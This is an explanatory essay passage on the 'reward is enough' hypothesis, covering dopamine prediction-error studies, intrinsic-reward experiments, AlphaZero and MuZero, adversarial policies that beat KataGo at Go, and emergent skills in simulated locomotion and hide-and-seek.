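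Suppose a monkey sees a light, hears a tone a second later, and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let α = ½ and γ = 1, with every estimate starting at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so for simplicity the value of waiting for it stays at 0.

| Round | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
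| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many rounds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many rounds, but with no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In round 1 the juice is completely unexpected, and the tone's value rises to 0.5. Because the tone now has value, its arrival in round 2 raises the light's value to 0.25. The light eventually becomes worth as much as the juice, although juice never comes straight after it.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes nearly this pattern in recordings from monkeys. The recorded cells are in the midbrain and release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in large parts of the brain. At first the cells fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal and didn't respond to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing fell below its normal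 rate at about the time the juice was due.

This striking match between an algorithm and a brain is good evidence that brains use something like a single number to learn from reward. But the monkeys could already see the light and hear the tone, so the recordings explain how a light became valuable to them, not how they gained the ability to see.

### Dopamine when there is nothing to gain

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic account, in which the dopamine signal passes a reward's value to the cue that predicts it. It also reviews evidence that dopamine is involved in learning well beyond this. For example, one rat might learn only that a tone is good, while another learns that the tone leads to juice. The classic account covers only the first kind of learning. If juice later makes both rats ill, the second rat can work out at once that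 the tone is no longer good.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats learned what each cue led to, even when it led only to another worthless cue, but the cues that came before the stimulation did not become valuable in themselves.

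Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats as they learned first that one neutral cue came before another, and later that cues could predict a reward. Dopamine release tracked prediction errors in both stages, including the first, which involved no reward.

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the reward prediction error. In their model, ANCCR, an animal learns by looking back from a reward to what might have caused it. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and juice follows 50 times, but juice never comes without the tone. The tone predicts juice only half the time, but an animal looking back from the juice would find that the tone came first every time. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in ANCCR the memory of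 earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart, and that dopamine indicates which events are likely causes.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* supports this view with experiments on mice. It reports that the amount a mouse learns from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse that gets 6 rewards in an hour should therefore learn ten times as much from each one as a mouse that gets 60, and about as much overall. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, by contrast, the method in the table would move a cue's value 47% of the way to its final level after 6 rewards and more than 99% after 60. Letting the learning rate depend on the interval would make the older theory fit these results, but the theory would still not explain why the rate varies this way.

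Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving animals extra rewards. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened it more than extra rewards that followed a different cue, which fits a forward-looking prediction error. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls this conclusion premature because, if animals treat the two cues as similar, a reward after either one helps preserve what they learned about both. The objection is reasonable, but it needs a separate test of whether the animals did treat the cues as similar.

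The hypothesis is compatible with either result, because it doesn't specify an algorithm and dopamine depends on reward in both theories. The rats' learning about worthless cues matters more, because it suggests that brains learn to predict events before there is any evidence that this will lead to reward.

### The best reward for a simulated bird

Animals also seem to enjoy things that bring no food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe monkeys working on mechanical puzzles for hours and rats crossing an electrified grid to explore somewhere new. The psychologist Clark Hull had traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger, or to things an animal had learned to associate with them. But exploring doesn't lose its appeal when it brings no food, as a learned pleasure would, and babies explore before they have had much chance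 to learn that it is useful. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploring rewarding in itself.

They tested whether this makes sense by searching for the best reward directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto had set out the framework in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* the year before. It has an outer search, which stands for evolution, and an inner one, which stands for learning. The programmer gives a simulated animal some reward r, lets it learn from r throughout its life, and then measures the fitness F(h) of its life history h. The best reward is

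r* = the r for which the average of F(h) over many environments is highest

The candidates always include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the animal only for what counts towards its fitness. So r* does at least as well as that reward, and the question is whether it does better.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived in a small grid of rooms with a box in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but the animal had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Each meal added 1 to its fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned rewards based on whether the animal was hungry and on the state of the boxes. The best one gave 0.7 or 0.3 for a meal, depending on whether both boxes were open, and also gave 0.1 or 0.2 when a hungry animal had just opened a box.

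An animal with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. With the best fitness-based reward, it mostly waited beside one box for it to close again. In another version, no food appeared during the first half of the animal's life, so the fitness-based reward gave it no reason to open boxes. The best reward still made opening a box less unpleasant than doing anything else while hungry, so the animal played with the boxes and already knew where to go when food appeared.

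The other experiment had a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird could see a worm only when it was standing on the same square. Its learning method also assumed, wrongly, that what it could see at any moment was all that mattered. Singh and colleagues compared the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs:

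| What the bird is rewarded for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating worms only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating worms, and doing things it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for worms usually got stuck because it kept expecting food where it had found food before. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing something new as to eating.

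The difference comes from the animal's limitations. Singh and colleagues point out that a fitness-based reward would be enough for an animal with a long enough life, a stable environment and a method sure to find the best policy. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that a person who fully understood the world would do best by wanting as many descendants as possible, but that without that understanding, it helps to value things like eating and sex for their own sake.

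These results challenge the claim that the choice of reward matters little. Rewarding a bird for each worm seems as ordinary as rewarding a machine for each pebble, yet the bird did worse than it did with no reward at all. Silver and colleagues can reply that this bird was a poor learner, and that one that remembered the corridors it had just visited would have done well with the worm reward alone. They are probably right, but they also say that every real agent has limited resources. Singh co-wrote both papers, and a footnote in *Reward is enough* cites the 2010 paper for the idea that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal.

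### Why people don't try to have as many children as possible

The bird's problem would be much worse for a person whose only reward was 1 for each child. Someone who became a parent at 25 would have had no feedback from reward for 25 years, including while learning to walk, talk and find food. Hunger gives feedback several times a day. The genome would also have to build a brain that was born able to recognise its own children, which is much harder than building one that likes sugar.

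People therefore inherit a liking for things that usually led to children in the past. Singh and colleagues describe even sex as only a predictor of reproductive success. Contraceptives have made sex a much poorer predictor within a few generations, but people like it as much as before.

Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argues that something similar is true of the reward itself. In his example, a person goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Since those thoughts were about pizza and friends, the person comes to want pizza and friends more. Thoughts about reward would become stronger only if the person had been having them. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.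 He thinks learning from reward doesn't usually produce such an agent, just as selection for genetic fitness didn't produce animals that try to maximise their fitness.

He also explains why the mathematical theorems don't settle the question. Some learning methods provably find the policy with the highest return, but only if they take every possibility into account. An agent like that would travel across the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. Many real people avoid trying it because they expect it to change what they care about.

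Turner's argument depends on how the learner works. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with him and thinks reward is the target of many learning algorithms. The worm-eating bird seems to be an example, since at every step it calculated which plan would bring the most reward and then followed that plan. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without such calculations. He also admits that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

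The reward-is-enough hypothesis allows that a person might learn to find pizza shops through reward without ever thinking about reward. Its claim that intelligence serves to maximise reward is harder to defend. Someone who understands addiction well enough to refuse cocaine uses intelligence to give up a large intrinsic reward. Defenders could say that the refusal serves fitness, or other rewards later in life, but choosing the reward after seeing the behaviour brings back the vagueness that Roitblat complained about.

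### What the gazelle already knows

A newborn gazelle that runs from a lion did not learn this from any reward in its own life. Silver and colleagues accept this, but argue that inborn knowledge has limits. A child might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, face polar bears or lions, build with ice or mud, and live through war or locusts. No brain could hold all the knowledge these different lives might require, so the child has to learn. Silver and colleagues expect longer lives in richer environments to depend more on learning.

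In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that learning adds comparatively little. Squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, foals can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch.

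But the genome can't specify the wiring connection by connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concludes that the genome contains compact rules for wiring a brain. A rule such as "connect to your neighbours" takes up very little space however many neurons follow it.

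Humans seem to inherit less ready-made behaviour than foals do. *Two notions of a goal* says that, with very few exceptions such as suckling, people have to learn from feedback which states to aim for. But they may still inherit a good deal of help with learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution probably built many specialised training signals into the brain, each teaching a different part of the cortex what the animal will need. Signals like these would suit a small genome, since specifying what to learn from takes much less information than specifying everything the animal will learn.

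Inborn knowledge would not weaken the main hypothesis if evolution counts as reward maximisation, because the gazelle's running would still come from reward, in the form of its ancestors' reproductive success. But inborn knowledge does weaken the claim that an animal's own reward is enough for it to become intelligent. Silver and colleagues get around this by saying that a reward-maximising agent will contain inborn knowledge "whenever required", through evolution in animals and through design in machines. But design differs from evolution, because an engineer who writes a lion detector into a robot is not maximising the robot's reward, and would deserve most of the credit if the robot then escaped from a lion.

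### Birdsong, spiders and extra signals

Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, makes this ambiguity his main complaint in his post *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). He thinks Silver and colleagues fail to distinguish learning within a lifetime from evolution. He considers their claim trivial if it is about evolution, which obviously produced perception and language, and mostly false for animals if it is about learning within a lifetime. "Trivial" is too strong, because we can learn little from one successful case about how often intelligence evolves, but his argument about lifetimes is more detailed.

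Byrnes's best example is a young bird learning to sing. One part of its brain controls the notes and should get more reward when the song sounds better. Another part decides whether to practise or look for food. Since a bad singer needs more practice, this part should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. A single reward signal therefore can't train both parts. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a bird that improves slowly would find practice dull just when it needs to continue. Drawing on work by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg, Byrnes reports that bird brains evolved to send different signals to the two parts.

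In principle, one distant reward such as finding a mate would favour both good notes and long practice. But the bird would get no feedback until it first tried to attract a mate, perhaps months later. Byrnes grants that a desire to sing well is roughly what evolution would favour, but he doubts that genes could build such a complicated desire into a bird's brain, or that most birds could even have the thought.

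His other biological example is a man called Ned who wakes up on a camping trip to find a huge spider running towards him. If Ned's brain changed all of its connections after every bad experience to make that experience less likely, he might sensibly become less keen on camping. But he might also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system might become less likely to classify a black shape as a spider, because those changes would spare him some fear too.

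The problem arises because the bad signal depends on what Ned sees. If only a bite counted as bad, failing to notice spiders would lead to more bites, and reward would favour good eyesight. But an animal that had to be bitten to learn might not live long, so brains calculate much of their reward from perception. Byrnes thinks brains avoid wishful thinking by training perception separately, largely on how well it predicts what comes next. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, seem to do little or no learning, so they can't learn to give reward for nothing.

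Silver and colleagues allow extra signals, as long as they help the agent get more reward. One they mention is the agent's own prediction of its future reward, which gives it richer feedback at every step, as the light and the tone did for the monkey. Byrnes expected this kind of answer and said he would accept it, but that it was not the impression he got from the paper or its title.

The two sides may therefore agree about what an intelligent system contains and disagree only about whether "reward is enough" describes it. Where the extra signals come from is still a factual question. We could credit reward with a signal that the agent developed because it brought more reward, but hardly with one that an engineer had to supply by hand. In the worm experiment, the outer search set the weight on novelty, but Singh and colleagues had chosen novelty for it to try. Animals seem to inherit most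 of these signals, which supports the idea that reproductive success was enough, given a very long search, but not that pleasure and pain are enough for one animal.

### Starting from goals

Some cognitive scientists think reward is the wrong place to start. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a set of states first, then a reward for each. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that both come from the agent's goal. In their example, someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat every route there as the same. If the person also wants coffee, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a 7th-century Buddhist philosopher, who held that we group different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

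Amir and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences over the kinds of experience an agent might have. Bowling and colleagues defined goals in nearly the same way, and proved that such preferences can be expressed as a reward whenever they satisfy the five axioms. Treating goals as basic is therefore compatible with reward in many cases. Amir and colleagues also say that play and curiosity are hard to express as maximising an external reward. That seems right, but the animal that played with boxes was maximising an internal reward. More usefully, they argue that a mind has to work out which differences matter before it can learn much from a reward. They leave open how an agent learns a model of its environment, which is a large part of what the hypothesis has to explain.

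Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, criticise the reward-is-enough hypothesis more directly. They argue that agents trained on one task's reward often struggle with tasks their training didn't reward, and that adding curiosity helps only partly, because the agent then learns the details of one environment. In their example from Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building, an agent motivated to control its surroundings might build a perfect wooden fortress in a forest, which is useless once the agent has to move to a desert. An agent motivated to be ready for anything would instead learn about building techniques and materials.

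To measure this readiness, Zhou and colleagues ask how well an agent can change its own knowledge in varied and predictable ways. If Z is what the agent knows now, Z′ is what it knows afterwards, and ω is the change it tries to make, then a given way of choosing changes scores

I(Z′; ω | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits, and the agent's readiness is the highest score it can reach. Suppose an agent that plays melodies can edit its store of musical patterns in eight equally likely ways. The score is 3 bits if each edit reliably gives a different result, and 0 if the results are random whichever edit it chooses. An agent with a high score can quickly adapt what it knows to a new tune.

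This departs from reward less than it first seems to. Zhou and colleagues propose an agent in which one part maintains the agent's knowledge and is trained to maximise the score as an intrinsic reward. Another part uses that knowledge to maximise an ordinary reward on each task. They mainly object to rewards tied to one task, and the reward they suggest instead is designed to produce adaptability, which makes it much more plausible than a reward for pebbles.

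## AlphaZero and a single reward for winning

Animals inherit too much to show what a single reward can produce on its own. A computer program, however, can start from random settings and learn from a reward its makers fixed in advance. The main evidence from artificial systems in *Reward is enough* is a program of this kind, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, trying to enclose territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them.

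Silver and colleagues write that researchers used to divide Go into separate abilities and use a different method for each, such as memorising sequences for openings and local search for tactics. Getting these parts to work together was very difficult. AlphaZero instead received a reward of 0 until the last move, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames together, along with skills that nobody had managed to formalise, such as balancing attack and defence. Silver and colleagues conclude that "maximising wins proved to be enough, in a simple environment such as Go".

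### How the programs learn

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero used no human games.

The program contains a neural network with two outputs. Given a position, it produces a probability p for each possible move and a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At first the network's settings are random and both outputs are worthless. They improve through a repeated cycle:

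1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations. Each exploration follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, where the network supplies p and v. The program then updates the average result of every move along that line.
2. The program picks a move, favouring those it explored most, and then does the same for the other side.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game gets a label z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
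4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z, and p moves closer to π, the share of explorations that each move received. The new network then plays the next games.

In step 4, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

together with a small term that stops the network's settings from growing too large. The first part measures the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's.

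In step 1, the program always follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, N(a) is how often the program has explored it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves. The network gave the first a probability of 0.8, and its eight explorations have averaged 0.1. The network gave the second a probability of 0.2, and its one exploration resulted in 0.5. The first move scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/9, or about 0.37, and the second scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.8, so the program explores the second move next. If that move ends up with 75 of 100 explorations, the network learns to give it a probability of about 0.75 instead of 0.2.

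AlphaZero's network learns from every move, even though the reward comes only at the end of the game. The first useful information comes from lines of play that reach the end, where the rules determine the result. Once the network can judge positions near the end, the search can use those judgements to assess earlier ones.

### From random moves to beating champions

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days and 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did,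 but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in a December 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave a fuller account in *Science* a year later, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero played against the leading chess program Stockfish, the leading shogi program Elmo, and AlphaGo Zero.

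| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games (2017) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Result over 100 games (2017) | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Training time (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Match result (2018) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 91.2% wins | 61% wins |

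In both papers, 5,000 chips generated the games. Another 64 chips trained the network in 2017, and 16 did so in 2018. The 2018 matches allowed far more time, with three hours per game instead of one minute per move. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second in chess, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, because its network directed the search towards promising moves.

AlphaZero's results are impressive for a single reward, but it played 44 million games of chess in training. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. A robot that has to deliver real letters can't practise on this scale.

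The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. It is the algorithm that is general, since DeepMind trained a separate copy from scratch for each game. The copy that plays chess can't play Go, and nothing it learned about chess helped the copies trained on Go and shogi. General intelligence, as the 2021 paper defines it, would require one agent that could play all three games and do much else.

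### Chess concepts that nobody rewarded

Strong play alone doesn't show whether AlphaZero learned anything like a human player's abilities or won in some entirely different way. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched the network for human concepts.

The researchers treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to any position. A simple concept gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one, mobility, measures how freely a player's pieces can move. Many of the concepts came from the formula that an older version of Stockfish uses to judge positions, and the researchers wrote 116 more, for features such as pins and forks.

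They then took positions from 100,000 human games and fed them to copies of the network saved at different points in its training. Each of the network's 20 layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that predicted the concept, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They tested each sum on positions they had not used to find the weights. For concepts measured on a scale, a score of 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no better than always guessing the average.

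The method has to be this simple because a more powerful one might compute mobility from the positions of the pieces, and a good score would then not be evidence about AlphaZero. As checks, the researchers also applied the method to the raw board and tried to predict random numbers in place of concepts.

Researchers could predict many chess concepts better from the inner layers of AlphaZero's network than from the raw board, so the network was computing something related to them. Many of these concepts appeared at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. Concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, the network's predictions of the result depended mainly on material (which pieces each side had left). King safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

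AlphaGo Zero had developed in a similar way. After three hours of training it greedily tried to capture stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it had grasped the basics of territory. But it was slow to understand ladders, zigzag chases across the board that people learn early. McGrath and colleagues also found that AlphaZero's chess didn't retrace the history of human chess. AlphaZero may even have concepts that humans lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in its games that are absent from human games, and describes how four top grandmasters tried to learn some of its new concepts from puzzles.

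McGrath and colleagues warn that their method finds only correlations, so a network could contain information about king safety without using it to choose moves. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) addresses this for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, by combining the same kind of probing with tests of whether AlphaZero can use each concept to win. By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all the helpful concepts. However, in a quarter of the tests that offered a move with no effect on the game, it still played one. People can prove that these moves are pointless, but avoiding them seems to have mattered less for winning.

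AlphaZero is the best direct evidence in this area that abilities can develop without rewards of their own. Nobody rewarded it for protecting its king, but it came to take king safety into account because doing so helped it win. The demand argument works here, and although the squirrel example took for granted that an agent would reach a high reward, AlphaZero did reach one, starting from random play. But the concepts it learned are all about chess, and a reward for winning at chess already measures chess ability. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that a reward for collecting pebbles would produce language, and AlphaZero doesn't test anything like that.

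### What the games supplied besides reward

AlphaZero had several advantages that a squirrel doesn't have:

- Its search used the exact rules to work out what position any sequence of moves would lead to, and to score finished games.
- Both players could see the whole board. A squirrel can't always see who is watching it bury a nut.
- Games were fast and cheap, and losing one did no damage.
- Its opponent was a copy of itself, so the opposition improved as it did.
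- DeepMind's engineers wrote the search procedure, and AlphaZero learned only how to direct it.

The fourth advantage solves the berry problem. If a beginner plays a champion and wins one game in a million, the result is almost always the same, and a game provides only about 0.00002 bits of information on average. Against an equally strong opponent, a win and a loss are equally likely, and each game provides a full bit. Self-play keeps the learner evenly matched from its first random moves to superhuman strength, much as a trainer gradually makes a task harder. Researchers have also used self-play outside board games, for example in simulated hide-and-seek.

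People built the search into AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so these programs provide no evidence that reward produces planning. "Reward is enough" includes planning among the abilities that a squirrel develops because it needs food. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the first version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

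DeepMind's next program, MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), removed the first advantage from planning, because its search doesn't use the rules. The network turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a set of numbers and learns how these numbers should change with each action. The numbers don't have to resemble a real position, as long as they lead to accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in the three board games and beat the previous best results on Atari games.

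This supports Sutton's remark to Hanson that the pursuit of reward can drive an agent to build a model of its world. But MuZero's designers chose to give it a model and a search that used the model. Training still required running the real games to provide positions and scores, and practice was still easy to get. MuZero also learned the Atari games without self-play, although many of them award points along the way, which makes learning easier than when the only reward is the final result.

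### A bad player that beats a superhuman one

A program trained on a reward for winning can earn that reward against any opponent, but it learns only from the opponents it meets. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this limit by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does, but it also learns to predict things such as the opponent's next move and who will own each point on the board, and its designers supplied some information about ladders by hand. These and other changes let it train with far less computation.

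The researchers trained an adversary, a second program whose only task was to beat KataGo. Like AlphaZero, it learned by trying to win, but it played against a fixed version of KataGo instead of against itself. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost almost every game, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

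The first adversary beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It found a different trick. It coaxes KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, quietly surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo's network typically gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary also beat the original KataGo, and went on winning when KataGo searched more deeply:

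| Positions KataGo explores per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it explores 4,096 positions per move. Exploring 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Yet both adversaries lose to amateurs, even though they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring trick by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

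This is close to an experiment in which the reward stays the same and the environment changes. KataGo and its adversary both learned by trying to win games of Go. KataGo played against itself and became superhuman. The adversary played against KataGo and became a poor player with one trick that won nearly every game, so it had no need to play well in general. KataGo had little need to watch for encircled rings, because its copies didn't set such traps well enough to punish it.

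An agent may acquire abilities beyond those its opponents demand. KataGo learned mainly from playing itself and still beats human professionals, whose style is different. But it had a weakness in an area where self-play had not pressured it to improve, and millions of games against itself did not fix it.

KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The existing adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the newer versions, even when that version explored only 32 positions per move. After more training, however, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo impractical.

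*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that it had not done so by then. A new adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which was exploring 4,096 positions per move. After the developer added examples of that attack to KataGo's training, another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version, which was exploring 65,536. Both rates are lower than against the original KataGo, so the extra training did help. Part of the problem may be the network's design, which might make large rings hard to represent however many examples it sees. The 2024 paper notes that the shapes inside the rings vary between attacks, but that people handle all of them easily. People don't need to practise against every shape because they know that a surrounded group can be captured.

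## Simple rewards in rich simulated worlds, from running to Minecraft

Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about rich environments, and they call Go a simple one. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI have come closer to rich environments by placing agents in simulated physical worlds with obstacles, movable objects and rivals. Most of the skills the agents learned in these experiments were not part of the reward. For example, if a simulated animal is rewarded only for distance and jumps because there is a ditch in its way, the skill came from the world rather than from a reward for jumping, although a designer also put the ditch there.

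### Running over rough ground

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess, TB, Silver and colleagues trained three simulated bodies to travel along obstacle courses. The planar walker has two legs and six powered joints, and can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. The quadruped has four legs and eight powered joints, and the humanoid has 21 powered joints. The courses contained hurdles, gaps, walls to weave between, platforms to jump onto or crouch under, and ramps and hills. The computer generated a new course for every attempt, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising one.

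At each step, the planar walker's reward was

r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10[h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

Here v is the walker's forward speed, and n runs from 1 when its torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down. The height of the torso above the feet is h, and [h < 0.3] is 1 if the walker has collapsed below that height and 0 otherwise. The last term grows with joint effort. Ignoring effort, an upright walker at the preferred height earns 10.5 at a speed of 1 and 0.5 if it stands still. The other two bodies also earned reward mainly for forward speed. The humanoid received a further 0.02 per step for staying on its feet and lost a little reward for straying from the middle of the track.

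The reward has no term for jumping, crouching or turning, and it slightly penalizes crouching and turning. A walker that crouches until its torso is 0.8 above its feet loses 0.4 per step, and a humanoid that steps one metre sideways to get around a wall loses 0.05. The agents learned these movements anyway, because a body stuck behind an obstacle gets almost no reward. The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and the quadruped learned which obstacles to climb and which to walk around. These skills came from the terrain, while the upright posture came largely from the reward and from a rule that ended an attempt when the body fell. The agents also received the height of the ground ahead as a list of numbers, so they didn't have to learn to see.

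To measure the effect of terrain, Heess and colleagues trained some walkers and quadrupeds on flat ground and others on hurdles, with the same reward. They then tested both groups with changes in friction, rubble underfoot, slopes, and stronger or weaker joints. The agents trained on hurdles generally coped better, and in some conditions much better. The comparison used only representative agents, so it shows a rough trend. Still, hurdles have little to do with friction, which suggests that training on the harder course produced a sturdier way of moving as well as better jumping.

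The arrangement of the obstacles mattered too. An agent learns to clear hurdles only if it sometimes clears one by accident, which almost never happens when they are very tall. The berry forager had the same problem. Heess and colleagues found that a walker improved faster on courses where the hurdles gradually got taller than on courses that mixed low and high ones at random. A more complicated world can therefore be easier to learn in if it contains easy versions of its hard problems.

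Results for the humanoid were much less reliable. They varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting points, and they were sensitive to the reward, the learning algorithm and the rule for ending an attempt. Some humanoids settled into odd-looking gaits. The claim that the choice of reward matters little was therefore weakest for the most complicated body. Heess and colleagues say they "do not claim that environmental variations will be sufficient".

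### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

Unlike a hurdle, a rival adapts as an agent improves. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated room with walls, boxes and two ramps. At each step, every hider earned 1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything. Agents also lost 10 for going too far outside the play area. They could move, grab objects, and lock objects in place so that the other team couldn't move them.

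The agents trained by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and each side's progress gave the other a new problem:

| Strategy | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters by locking boxes together or against walls | About 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
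| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

These figures vary between runs. When Baker and colleagues timed the training, the fourth strategy took 132 million games and 34 hours.

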